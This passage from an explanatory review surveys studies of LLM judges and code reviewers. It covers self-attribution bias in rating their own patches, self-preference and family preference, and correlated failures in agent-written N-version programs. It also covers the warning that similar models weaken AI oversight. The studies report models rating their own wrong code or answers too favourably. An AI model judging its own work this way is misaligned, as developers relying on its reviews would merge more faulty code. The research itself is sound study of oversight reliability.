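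Tsui also looked for the effect inside two small models. For Llama-3.1-8B, Tsui calculated the average difference in the model's internal activity between the two conditions, then subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed an error in its own turn. This raised the share of correct answers on school maths from 2% to 31%, while a random change of the same size left it below 3%. So the model represents whose turn it is in a way that affects whether it makes a correction. "Wait" barely changed the activity in that direction, so it must work through a different mechanism.

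### Asking the model to check

In Tsui's comparison, unlike in code review, nobody asks the model to check anything when the error is in its own turn. The model continues its reply, whereas a user who states that 1 + 1 is 3 invites a response. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the error's apparent author from the effect of its position in the conversation.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, came closer to review by telling the model in every condition to audit its work and name any mistake. Before the audit, they inserted a wrong intermediate step into the model's reasoning. In some conditions, they also repeated that step word for word in a new message labelled as coming from the user, a tool or the system's stored memory. They used maths and logic puzzles and left code debugging to future work.

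In ten of 12 combinations of model and task, the best label raised the share of errors that the models named by a statistically significant 23 to 93 percentage points. Qwen2.5-72B named 17% of the wrong steps in its own maths reasoning and 70% when the same steps appeared as stored memory. Its final answers were right about as often in both conditions, at 77% and 80%, so when the steps appeared as its own reasoning, it usually reached the correct result without mentioning the mistake. This hardly matters to someone solving a maths problem, but a code reviewer's job is to report mistakes, and it is no use if it silently reads the code as if it were correct.

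The label's role explains only part of this gain, because repeating a wrong step also points the model to it. When the researchers repeated the step between plain markers, without a new role, Qwen2.5-72B named 40% of the errors. A system message with a nonsense label did no better, at 30%, so the word "memory" contributed a good deal. Chen and colleagues tested only problems on which the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted, with just 30 per combination. Models that already named most errors in their own reasoning gained little.

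### Rating the same patch in three places

The most direct evidence about code comes from *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), which used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from open-source projects. For each issue, a model writes a patch (a small change to the existing code), and the project's tests determine whether it works. Khullar and colleagues chose issues that an older Llama model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. The models wrote each patch in one pass and then rated its correctness from 1 to 10.

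The model rated patches in three settings. In the first, it received the issue and a "proposed code patch" in a new conversation. In the second, it wrote the patch and rated it in the same reply. In the third, the patch appeared in the model's previous turn, and the user then asked for a rating. The scoring instructions were the same in all three.

The researchers used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Random ratings score 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. The reviewer in the earlier bell-curve example, which correctly identified the faulty program in a pair 76% of the time, has an AUROC of 0.76.

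When GPT-5 rated its own patches, it scored a failing patch above a passing one about 1% of the time in a new conversation (AUROC 0.99), 11% in the same reply as the patch (0.89) and 8% in the next turn (0.92).

The fall in AUROC means that some patches' ratings rose more than others, since an equal rise for every patch would not change their order. Khullar and colleagues found that ratings rose most for the failing patches. The scale may be partly responsible, since a patch already rated 9 can rise by only one point. Either way, a developer who merges every patch above some cutoff would merge more wrong ones.

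Conversation format alone doesn't explain the result. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in all three settings, even though two of them presented the patches as Claude's own. Across the models tested, ratings rose mainly when the model had actually written the patch. The effect apparently requires the patch to be in the model's own turn and the model to recognise it in some way, perhaps because the code is what it would have written. A team that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of patches by other models could therefore miss a problem that appears when the model reviews its own patches.

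Explicitly telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect. In a new conversation, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of one another on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not reliably reduce the bias. Both tests asked for ratings of the security risk of patches that contained vulnerabilities, and results could differ for ratings of correctness. The second result contrasts with Tsui's, where reasoning models had almost no blind spot. Tsui counted a success whenever a model reached the right answer, which extra reasoning makes easier, while Khullar and colleagues measured the grade a model gave to finished work.

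The AUROC of 0.99 in a new conversation contrasts with the GPT models' poor results in BOBA-Bench, but this test was easier. The models wrote each patch in a single pass without being able to run tests, so obvious mistakes presumably remained. The patches also address different issues, so a model can score well partly by noticing which issues are hard. The pairing in BOBA-Bench prevented this. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 is still good evidence of a framing effect, but the 0.99 is weak evidence of how reliable a fresh review is in practice.

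### The advice to review in a fresh session

Programmers often hear that they should have a model review its code in a new session. Anthropic's *Best practices* guide to its coding agent, Claude Code, recommends this because Claude "won't be biased toward code it just wrote". Course slides from UT Austin give the same advice but caution that a new context is "not automatically smarter". Anthropic also warns that a model told to look for gaps tends to list a few in good code too, a risk that a new session does not remove.

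*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the advice directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 files in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each file, each of a different kind, including factual mistakes, internal contradictions and omissions. For example, a program that counts business days was changed to count Saturdays as working days. The same model reviewed every file three times under each of four arrangements.

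Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the reviewer's findings that match a planted error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, and for a single review it simplifies to

F1 = 2 × matched errors / (findings reported + errors planted).

A reviewer that reports eight findings, two of which match the five planted errors, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 4/13, or 31%. Missed errors and false alarms both lower F1, as does reporting a genuine defect that nobody planted.

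The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that reviews in a new session beat reviews in the original session, with a p-value of 0.008. That test used only the first of the three runs. While reusing the data for a later study, published in October, Song audited the records and found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third run of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song could not confirm that the descriptions were unedited model output and excluded the run.

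| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, file only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Original session | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| Original session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
| New session, file and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |

The new session led by 1.5 points without the excluded run, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.26). Including that run would have made the difference significant (p = 0.043), so the conclusion depended on records that nobody could verify. Song also withdrew the claim that the new session had ranked first in every run, as it had done so only in the first.

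The original p-value was small because it measured how consistent the advantage was across the 30 files within one run. It did not measure how much the result would vary if the model reviewed the same files again. That variation was large, with the new-session score falling by 12 points between the first run and the second. The raw output of every review would have settled the question of the third run, but Song had it only for the models from other developers in the October study.

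A new session may still help, despite the corrected result. Runs varied so much that a benefit of several points could easily have gone undetected. On the ten code files, the new session scored 40.7% and the original session 37.0%, but Song did not test that difference.

The comparison also changes more than the session. The model could see the user's request in the original session but only the file in the new one. The last row of the table comes from a new session that did include the request, so it comes closer to isolating the effect of removing the conversation. It scored 3.3 points lower than the original session. The new sessions also produced reviews in English, while the original sessions produced them in Korean. The matching program compared the reviews' wording with Korean descriptions, so the English reviews may have lost some credit.

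One difference that remained after the audit was that a second review in the original session scored lower than a review in a new session (p = 0.004). Song concludes that a second review is better done in a new session. But in Song's experiment script, the prompt for the second review asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. That steers the model away from errors it has already found, so the score would probably have dropped anyway.

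Discarding the conversation can also make models worse at repairing code. *A-ProS* (2026) tested models on 47 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces, giving them a verdict on each failed attempt and up to three more tries. GPT-5 working with DeepSeek solved 40.4% of the problems with the conversation intact, and 29.8% when the researchers cleared it before each new attempt. The difference is only five problems, but a record of failed attempts is plainly useful for repair, though it may not be for review.

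### Errors that a new session leaves in place

A model that misread a requirement when it wrote the code may well misread it again in a new session. Experiments with inserted errors can't test this, because the model did not make the error itself. Tsui's models, for example, could presumably all add 1 and 1 correctly. Song's planted errors have a similar limitation. Separate sessions added them after the files were finished, so the original conversation contained no reasoning that led to them for a new session to remove.

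Tsui also ran a smaller test on errors that models had made themselves. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had answered maths problems and factual questions wrongly and not corrected themselves. When Tsui presented the same errors as coming from a user, the models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Some of the maths problems came from olympiads and were probably too hard for such small models, but the figure was still no higher than 12.5% without them. Changing the apparent author therefore led the models to correct only a few of their own errors.

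Song's October study supports the same conclusion. It measured the overlap between two reviews as the number of planted errors both found divided by the number at least one found. A new-session review and an original-session review overlapped by 59.9% on average. Two new-session reviews overlapped by 52.2% and two original-session reviews by 61.8%, so changing the session did not noticeably change which errors the model found.

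Suppose a model accepts 80 of its 100 wrong programs in the conversation that produced them and 60 in a new session, while equally capable models accept 45. Framing accounts for the 20 acceptances that the new session prevents. The model still accepts 15 more programs than its peers, either because it misreads the task the same way when writing and reviewing or because it prefers familiar code. Relabelling the author would not distinguish these two causes, since both would persist in the new session.

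## Whether judges favour output from their own model or family

Unlike self-attribution bias, self-preference can arise when nothing indicates who wrote an answer, so it can persist in a new session. In that case, the cause must be something in the answer itself, such as a familiar style or a mistake the judge would also make.

Much of the research on self-preference began with summaries of news articles. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models prefer their own summaries because they recognise them. The researchers trained models on a small number of examples to distinguish their own summaries from others. The better a model became at this, the more it preferred its own summaries, which the researchers called initial evidence for their explanation.

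Judges might also favour their own output without recognising it. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text, and perplexity measures how improbable the text is overall. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges rated low-perplexity answers more highly than people did, according to a summary in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026). A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so a general preference for low-perplexity text would look like self-preference. It would also extend to text from related models that write similarly. For the same reason, a model reviewing code might fail to flag a bug that it or a related model was likely to write.

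### Separating preference from quality

A strong model may prefer its own answers simply because they are better. In one comparison of answers to general instructions, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own over those of Llama-3.1-70B 52.3% of the time, while Llama chose Qwen's 50.0% of the time. A panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen underrated its own answers, even though it chose them more often than Llama did.

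The example comes from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, who call the panel's verdict a gold judgment. Their DBG score is the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge:

DBG = share of comparisons a judge awards to its own answers − share the gold judgment awards to them.

Qwen's score here is −2.2 percentage points. The panel also consists of language models, but it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

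DBG scores were much lower for larger models. The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points, and the 14-billion version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend large models as judges. But a judge that guesses can also have a high DBG score. If a weak model deserves to win 5% of comparisons but picks winners at random, it will award itself about 50% and score about 45 points without any favouritism.

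Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this using the same data. In comparisons that a judge's own answer deserved to lose, they replaced that answer with another model's losing answer. The 0.5-billion model gave its own losing answers a 49.8% chance of being better and other models' losing answers 50.0%, so its high DBG score was almost entirely due to guessing. The 32-billion model gave its own losing answers only a 22.3% chance, but this was 11.9 points more than it gave other models' losing answers. With this control, the larger model was more biased than the smaller one, though still the better judge.

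Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the earlier work on news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less support than other models' inferior summaries. This weakens the case that these two models favoured themselves, although the result depends on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were inferior.

Another approach is to estimate self-preference and family preference together in a regression. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used a model that is roughly

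judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if a relative wrote it).

The baseline accounts for how lenient or strict a judge is in general, and β for how closely it follows human opinion. In the paper's example, β is 0.8 and γ, the amount added when the judge scores its own answer, is 0.25. If people score an answer at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

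They applied the regression to answers by nine models to 596 questions and summarisation tasks, with three people rating each answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers and those of other models in their families. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human ratings warranted. These estimates depend on the accuracy of the human ratings, because a judge that gave its own answers credit for some merit the raters missed would appear to favour itself.

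Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared only answers of nearly equal quality. Two strong models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers paired answers whose average scores differed by no more than 0.25 points. Across 20 models, greater capability was often unrelated to self-preference or associated with more of it. The matching was imperfect because the two scoring models typically differed by 0.38 points on the same answer.

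### Choosing between programs with known test results

Code avoids much of this difficulty because tests can establish which program is correct. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 open-weight models compare their own answers with those of seven other models. One of the three tasks was MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extensive tests. Each judge saw both programs without the models' names, in both orders, and could call a tie.

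Across the 11 models, those that solved a larger share of the problems were generally better at picking the correct program when only one of the two was correct (a correlation of 0.90). Much of the models' preference for their own programs was also justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own program in these comparisons, that program was correct 85% of the time.

When a judge's own program was wrong and the other was correct, the judge still preferred its own in 40% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. Chen, Wei and colleagues call this harmful self-preference. Stronger models were more prone to it in mathematics and factual knowledge, but the relationship was weaker for code. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest rate on code, at 68%, compared with 44% for the later Llama-3.3-70B.

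These rates do not control for the difficulty of the problem. A model that failed a problem may find it too hard to recognise a correct solution, whichever model wrote the wrong one. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with their control, which compares the same correct program with the judge's own wrong program and with other models' wrong programs. The table shows the average probability that each judge gave to the wrong program being better, so its figures are not directly comparable with the rates above, which count final verdicts.

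| Judge | Its own wrong program | Other models' wrong programs | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 50.1% | 50.5% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 38.4% | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25.8% | 18.9% | +6.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15.3% | 14.8% | +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28.0% | 28.3% | −0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.6% | 28.6% | +1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.8% | 31.3% | +6.5 |
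| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7% | 29.7% | +9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.9% | 22.9% | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 41.0% | 32.6% | +8.4 |

Seven judges significantly favoured their own wrong programs, though Llama-3.1-8B did so by only one point. The other four showed no clear preference. Even Qwen2.5-72B, which had the largest difference, would have given another model's wrong programs most of the support it gave its own. The samples were small, at 45 to 147 wrong programs per judge.

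The control also changes the case for having judges reason before they decide. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to choose their own wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that it did not consistently reduce the difference between how often judges chose their own wrong answers and other models', and in the Qwen models the difference seemed to grow. Reasoning probably makes judges more accurate overall and so less likely to support any wrong answer, but not necessarily impartial.

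### Preference for the same family

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour their own family using four open-weight families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 general prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments. No model judged its own answers. An answer received full support if it won in both orders and half support if the orders gave different winners.

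Awuni and colleagues measured family preference by keeping the answers the same and changing the judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families mixes preference with quality, because the judge's family may write better answers. The table shows both measures, with the comparison between families calculated from the study's support figures.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Support from the other three judges | Lead over other families, same judge (points) | Lead over other judges, same answers (points) |
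|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | 7.6 |

With the answers held fixed, judges favoured their own family's answers by an average of 6.7 points, and the preference was significant for every family. It was the same for Qwen's judge and Yi's. On the first measure, Qwen's judge looks strongly biased and Yi's impartial because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. The true preference may be larger, because judges changed their choice in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and these pairs count as ties.

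The study also tested the familiarity explanation. Judges gave each token an average probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and 25% in answers from others. A shared family multiplied the odds of support by about 1.35 before the researchers accounted for this difference, and by 1.12 afterwards. The regression coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiarity may therefore explain much of the preference, but the test doesn't establish cause, since judges may also find good answers more predictable. A better test would change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

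Newer models still favour their own answers. Ansari and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, rank one another's answers to 620 medical questions. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. This preference appeared even when the judges weren't told which model wrote each answer, and telling them slightly reduced it.

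The evidence for family preference is much thinner for code, which Awuni and colleagues did not test. The Java results of Crupi and colleagues allow a rough version of the calculation. GPT-4-turbo overrated its own functions by 0.41, 0.13 more than its average for all eight generators. The other four of the five most reliable judges rated those functions close to their own averages, so GPT-4-turbo gave its own code about 0.13 extra. It gave functions by GPT-3.5, its only relative in the study, about 0.03 extra. Three of the other four judges were harsher on their own code than the rest were, by 0.02 to 0.05, and GPT-3.5 showed no difference. None of these figures comes with a significance test.

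Roytburg and colleagues provide indirect evidence on whether judges favour models in their own family. Some of the wrong answers in their control came from such models. If judges favoured these models almost as much as themselves, removing those answers should have increased the measured self-preference. Removing them made little difference, although this analysis combined code with other tasks.

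If the familiarity explanation is right, models should also judge human-written code more harshly. In the Crupi study, GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions, all of which passed their tests, compared with 28% of correct Java functions overall. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a model. The rate may also be higher because the human functions covered every problem, including those too difficult for the models to solve.

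### Comparing only wrong answers

The most relevant design for error detection uses only wrong answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, used it with six open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model reviewed wrong answers from all six, in a new conversation and without being told which model had written them. The researchers then tested whether models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

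The statistical model adjusts for each reviewer's general leniency and for how convincing each generator's mistakes are, so it estimates something close to an own-model penalty. The result is an odds ratio, which shows how many times higher the odds of acceptance are for the reviewer's own errors than for other models' errors. Odds are the chance of acceptance divided by the chance of rejection. The ratio ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models.

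If a reviewer accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1.5), it would accept 78% of its own wrong answers at an odds ratio of 2.32 and 93% at a ratio of 8.53. A reviewer that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept 37% and 68% of its own at the same two ratios.

The odds ratio combines self-preference with repeated misunderstanding, so it doesn't by itself show that the models favoured their own answers. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again, 79% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. A model that would make the same mistake again could accept the wrong answer for that reason alone. A developer misses the same number of bugs whichever the cause, but asking the reviewer to be impartial would address only self-preference.

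No published study appears to have estimated this odds ratio for code. The experiment by Roytburg and colleagues comes closest, but its judges chose between a wrong program and a correct one instead of accepting or rejecting a single program.

The acceptance rates from BOBA-Bench give a rough idea of what such a study might find. They imply an odds ratio of about 3.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, about 2.1 for Opus 5 and roughly 3.5 to 5.5 for the three GPT models. These are similar to the medical results, but they don't adjust for how hard each generator's errors are to detect. Odds ratios are also unstable when acceptance rates are near 100%. GLM-5.3 accepted all but about two of its own 109 wrong programs, so its ratio of about 3 depends on those two.

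### Self-preference and finding bugs

Most preference scores come from choosing between two answers, which is a different task from reviewing a single change. Preferring one correct program to another does no harm to code review, and the scores don't show how much correct code a judge would reject. In BOBA-Bench, the leniency that made the GPT models miss their own bugs also prevented false alarms.

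A useless reviewer, such as one that approves everything, can also have a low self-preference score. In the Python experiment by Roytburg and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B showed no self-preference but gave wrong programs about a 50% chance of being better, which is no better than guessing. Qwen2.5-72B had the strongest self-preference of the 11 judges, yet it gave its own wrong programs only a 26% chance. A developer who picked the less biased model would therefore get the worse reviewer, even for code written by Qwen2.5-72B.

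## Whether programs written by different models fail on the same inputs

A reviewer may miss an error because it would have made the same error itself. Researchers can measure how often models share errors by having several models write the same program and checking whether the programs fail on the same inputs. This method requires no reviewing and is older than language models.

### The 1986 experiment

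In N-version programming, separately written programs vote on an output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of whether such programs fail independently.

Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification for part of a hypothetical anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, evaluates 15 conditions, and determines whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

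Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. The Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that chance would have produced about 127 shared failures. One Irvine program failed on 936 inputs, including all 323 on which one Virginia program failed. If the two had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

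Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Programs with the same mistake didn't always fail on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not when a program compares only six significant digits. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made two programs fail on the same input only eight times. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that programs also often failed together because of faults that looked unrelated and sat in different parts of the code.

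Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students had argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA group had since tested 20 programs, developed in much the way the critics recommended, and had also found that failures were not independent.

### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

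Ron and colleagues ran 23 models in five coding agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model to implement the same specification in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of these 69 configurations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Most of the other 21 produced no usable program, and only four failed by giving a wrong output.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
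|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 127 | 115 |
| Average failures when three programs vote | about 40 | 131 |

The agents' shared failures were 3.7 times the number expected by chance, compared with about ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't mean that the agents' programs failed more independently, because one of them failed on 10,469 inputs, often enough to coincide with other programs' failures by chance. That program accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected shared failures. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and the observed number would still be 429.

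Failures on nearly all of the 429 inputs seem to come from one mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs and two others failing together on ten more. In that case, a vote among three programs would fail on the 419 inputs whenever at least two of the three were among the 18, which is true of 5,406 of the 17,296 possible trios. The other two programs would cause failures in 46 more trios, one for each possible third member. The total, 5,452, is exactly the number of trios in which Ron and colleagues observed a failure. The count of 429 therefore reflects how often random inputs triggered one common mistake, and is a poor measure of how many different mistakes the agents shared.

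### The enclosing-circle mistake

Some of the 15 conditions depend on whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Checking this requires the radius of the smallest circle that encloses all three points. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three.

The two circles are the same unless the triangle has an angle over 90 degrees, in which case the circle through its corners is larger than it needs to be. For example, a circle of radius 4 around (0, 0) passes through (−4, 0) and (4, 0) and has (0, 2) inside it. The circle through all three points has its centre at (0, −3) and a radius of 5. If the permitted radius is 4.5, the points fit, but a program that calculates the circumcircle will report that they don't.

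A program can contain this mistake and still look sound. One faulty Pascal program by Claude Sonnet 4.5 sensibly checks first that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, but then calculates the wrong circle. The mistake also rarely affects the output. At 419 failures per million inputs, a faulty program has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared errors to weaknesses in the specification. That is doubtful for the circle errors, because the specification is clear that the program must check whether the points can be contained "within or on a circle", and the geometry is easy to get wrong. Their explanation fits a smaller group of failures better. Some programs by a Gemini model measured an angle in the opposite direction from the reference program, which changed the result in borderline cases. The specification allows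 either direction, so these may not have been errors.

Two failing programs were only modestly less likely to fail on exactly the same inputs when they came from different agent systems. This happened in 34 of 52 pairs from the same system (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different systems (55%). The rate was also 55% for pairs of failing programs in different languages.

These percentages exclude the programs that never failed, which include all 11 Codex programs, written by GPT models. Of the other 37 programs, 21 failed on at least one of the million inputs. The circle mistake was therefore common across several model families but absent from the GPT family. The experiment used a single specification and one attempt per configuration, so it can't show whether GPT models generally make different mistakes or just happened to get this piece of geometry right.

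### Why voting helped less than it seems

Majority voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with agents is useful. Much of the gain came from outvoting the one very bad program. Without that program, the average would be about 173 failures for a single program and 123 for a vote among three.

Voting helped the students' programs much more than the agent-written ones, even though the students' programs were less reliable individually. It reduced their average number of failures from about 700 to about 40. Their faults seem to have been more varied, so when one of the three programs was wrong, the other two were usually right. A vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and 18 of the 48 agent-written programs shared a mistake.

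In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) compared ways of choosing among solutions by ten models from five families. Choosing the solution most similar to the others tended to promote common wrong answers, a problem they call the "popularity trap". Favouring diverse solutions worked much better, achieving up to 95% of what a perfect choice would have.

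### Failures on 224 programming problems

The circle mistake might be peculiar to one specification. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems of moderate difficulty. Each model attempted every problem five times for each combination of five languages and three prompts, producing about 200,000 programs in total. The models included GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Haiku and several small open-weight models, but none of the strongest systems of 2026. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests.

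The number of failures two programs are expected to share by chance is FᵢFⱼ / T, where Fᵢ and Fⱼ are their failure counts and T is the number of tests. Each pair's score is the actual number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation of the difference. For example, if two programs each fail three tests out of ten, the expected number of shared failures is 0.9. If they fail the same three, the excess is 2.1 and the score is 3.

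On ordinary inputs, the average score was 2.04, and 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than independence predicts. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, the average score was 3.39, and 71.8% of pairs did so. Part of this increase is probably due to the larger number of edge-case tests. The problems had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases on average, and a pair of programs can score at most 3 on ten tests but about 4.5 on 21. More tests also make it easier for a given correlation to reach significance.

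Analysing edge cases separately also doesn't fully remove the effect of tests that are hard for every model. The 66% therefore shows that failures coincide, but not that the models' common training is responsible.

Comparing pairs from the same model with pairs from different models is more informative because both face the same hard tests. Two programs by the same model had a higher average score than two by different models, by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on edge cases. Changing the prompt made a difference of only 0.03, even though one prompt asked for an unconventional solution. In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) had similarly concluded that minor changes in the student programmers' working conditions seemed unlikely to prevent the faults that caused shared failures.

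Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the possible benefit of voting was achieved. Suppose single programs are right 80% of the time, and a vote among three would be right 90% of the time if their failures were independent. If the vote is actually right 84% of the time, it gains 4 of the possible 10 percentage points, a fraction of 0.4. The table gives this fraction for votes among three programs.

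| Characteristic | Same for all three programs | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, but voting still achieved only 0.44 of the possible gain. Adding two more programs did not change that share, and it lowered the share to 0.24 when a single model wrote all the programs. No combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. Its reliability was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for the best pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini.

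The experiment shows that programs written by the same model share more failures than programs written by different models. The published results do not show whether different models from the same family share more failures than unrelated models. The twelve models include three from the Qwen line and two from the Claude line, so the data would allow a rough comparison.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault. They used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size, when the answer depended on how values were arranged in the grid. Counting shared failures can therefore miss a common mistake. On another problem, 254 programs were too slow for large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models wrote none. The count of shared failures is high here partly because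 any slow program will fail the largest tests.

### Shared wrong answers on general benchmarks

The best evidence on whether models from the same developer or family make the same errors comes from multiple-choice questions, because public leaderboards store the answers of hundreds of models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs of models did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On a larger leaderboard run by Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

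Kim and colleagues then used a regression to estimate what made two models more likely to agree on wrong answers. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rose by about 5 points. On HELM, the same increase in accuracy added 13.5 points and a shared developer added 2.2. Models from one family make more similar errors, but on HELM two accurate models from different developers tended to agree on wrong answers more often than two average models from the same developer.

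Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure they call CAPA, for "chance adjusted probabilistic agreement". Two models that are usually right will usually agree, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

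Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement assumes that the models are independent. If p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities they give to the right answer, and each question has n options, it is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1).

If two models have an average accuracy of 0.7 on four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52, where 0.49 is the chance that both are right and 0.03 is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. If they agree on 76% of the questions, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

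Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. CAPA, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap, was higher in the more accurate groups. They warn that relying on models to check other models may become riskier as the models improve.

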